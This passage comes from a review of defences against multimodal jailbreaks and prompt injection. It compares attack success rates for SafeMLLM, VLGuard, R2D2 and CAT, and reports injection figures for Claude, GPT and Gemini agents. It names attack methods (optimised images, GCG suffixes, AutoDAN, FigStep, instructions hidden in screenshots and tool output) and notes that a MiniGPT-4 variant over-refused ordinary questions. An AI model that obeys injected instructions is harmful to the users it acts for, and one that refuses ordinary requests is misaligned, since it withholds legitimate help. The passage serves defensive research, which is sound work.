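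Yin and colleagues compared SafeMLLM with VLGuard and two defences built for text-only language models, R2D2 and CAT. R2D2 trains against adversarial text made of real tokens, while CAT trains against continuous changes to the embeddings. The researchers applied R2D2 and CAT to the language model alone, then connected it to the vision encoder. The table gives average attack success rates on two LLaVA models.

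| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image optimised for agreement | 67.0% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Image optimised for toxic text | 48.8% | 8.8% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG text suffix | 63.0% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Readable adversarial text (AutoDAN) | 82.5% | 71.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

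The difference between R2D2 and CAT is the most useful evidence on whether a text defence can stop adversarial images. Neither used any pictures in training, but CAT gave much more protection against optimised images. Across all six VLMs, CAT reduced the success rate of images optimised for agreement from 64.0% to 19.8%, while R2D2 reduced it to 32.0%. We would expect this if the important step is to train on vectors that no word can produce, but the two methods may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The earlier Chameleon result also suggests that text defences can stop adversarial images, since Circuit Breakers was trained on text and stopped image attacks on that model.

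Fine-tuning on VLGuard nearly eliminated FigStep's success but did little against GCG suffixes or images optimised to make the model agree. Chen and colleagues had reported that a GCG suffix succeeded only 5.5% of the time on a LLaVA model fine-tuned on VLGuard, but they had optimised one suffix on the original model and reused it. Yin and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned model directly and succeeded 79% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version. The two studies also used different requests and judges, but a defence can look much stronger when the attacker doesn't adapt to it.

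Yin and colleagues also tested SafeMLLM with parts removed. On InstructBLIP-13B, images optimised for agreement succeeded 0% of the time against the full method, 23% without the training vectors in the image's position, and 1% without those after the request. On LLaVA, however, the position of the vectors made almost no difference.

When MiniGPT-4 was trained with SafeMLLM but without harmless examples, it refused so many ordinary questions that its helpfulness score fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10. Including harmless examples largely preserved the models' scores. However, this test used 100 ordinary questions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous, so we can't compare its results directly with the wrong refusals on MOSSBench. Stronger attacks may also succeed where the tested ones failed, as the search algorithms in *Claudini* did against a model trained to resist prompt injection.

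*Adversary-Aware DPO* (2025) uses a similar idea in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. It searches for the worst changes to the image's pixels or to the model's internal representation of the image and text together. It does not search over words because doing so takes a lot of compute and often gives poor results.

### Checking the reply

A filter on the model's reply works the same way whether the attack came through typed text, drawn writing or optimised pixels, because the reply is text in every case. Azulay and colleagues found that such a classifier caught the vast majority of their visual jailbreaks. Reply filters are less suited to prompt injection, where the harmful output may be an email or click that looks ordinary without its context.

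### What developers measure on current models

Image attacks could do the most practical damage when they target agents that read screenshots. Yet no developer or independent evaluator appears to have published success rates for the same injected instruction delivered as text and as an image, with the same agent and task. The available figures are usually broken down by the agent's setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published injection tests for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), OpenAI published one for GPT-5.5, covering connections to outside services, and Google published none for Gemini 3.

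In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the success of prompt injection depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards outside the model lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

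The tasks and the opportunities for attack also differed, so this is not purely a comparison of text with screenshots. The figures also show that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts instead of 200.

Browser agents have become better at resisting attacks since late 2025. Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. With that many scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan,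 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A browser agent may receive a page as text, as a screenshot or as both, so even a very low overall attack success rate doesn't show how well the model resists instructions in images. These figures also don't separate attacks that use readable text from those that use optimised pixel patterns. A model could have learned to ignore written commands on web pages without becoming any more robust to small changes in an image.

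OpenAI's published tests leave the same question open. Its system card for GPT-5.2 covers instructions hidden in the output of connected services and function calls. OpenAI warns there that the test data came from the same collections as the training data, so the results don't show how the model handles new attacks. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat and higher rates for those arriving through tools and outside content. That comparison separates the user's message from outside material, which may be text or images.
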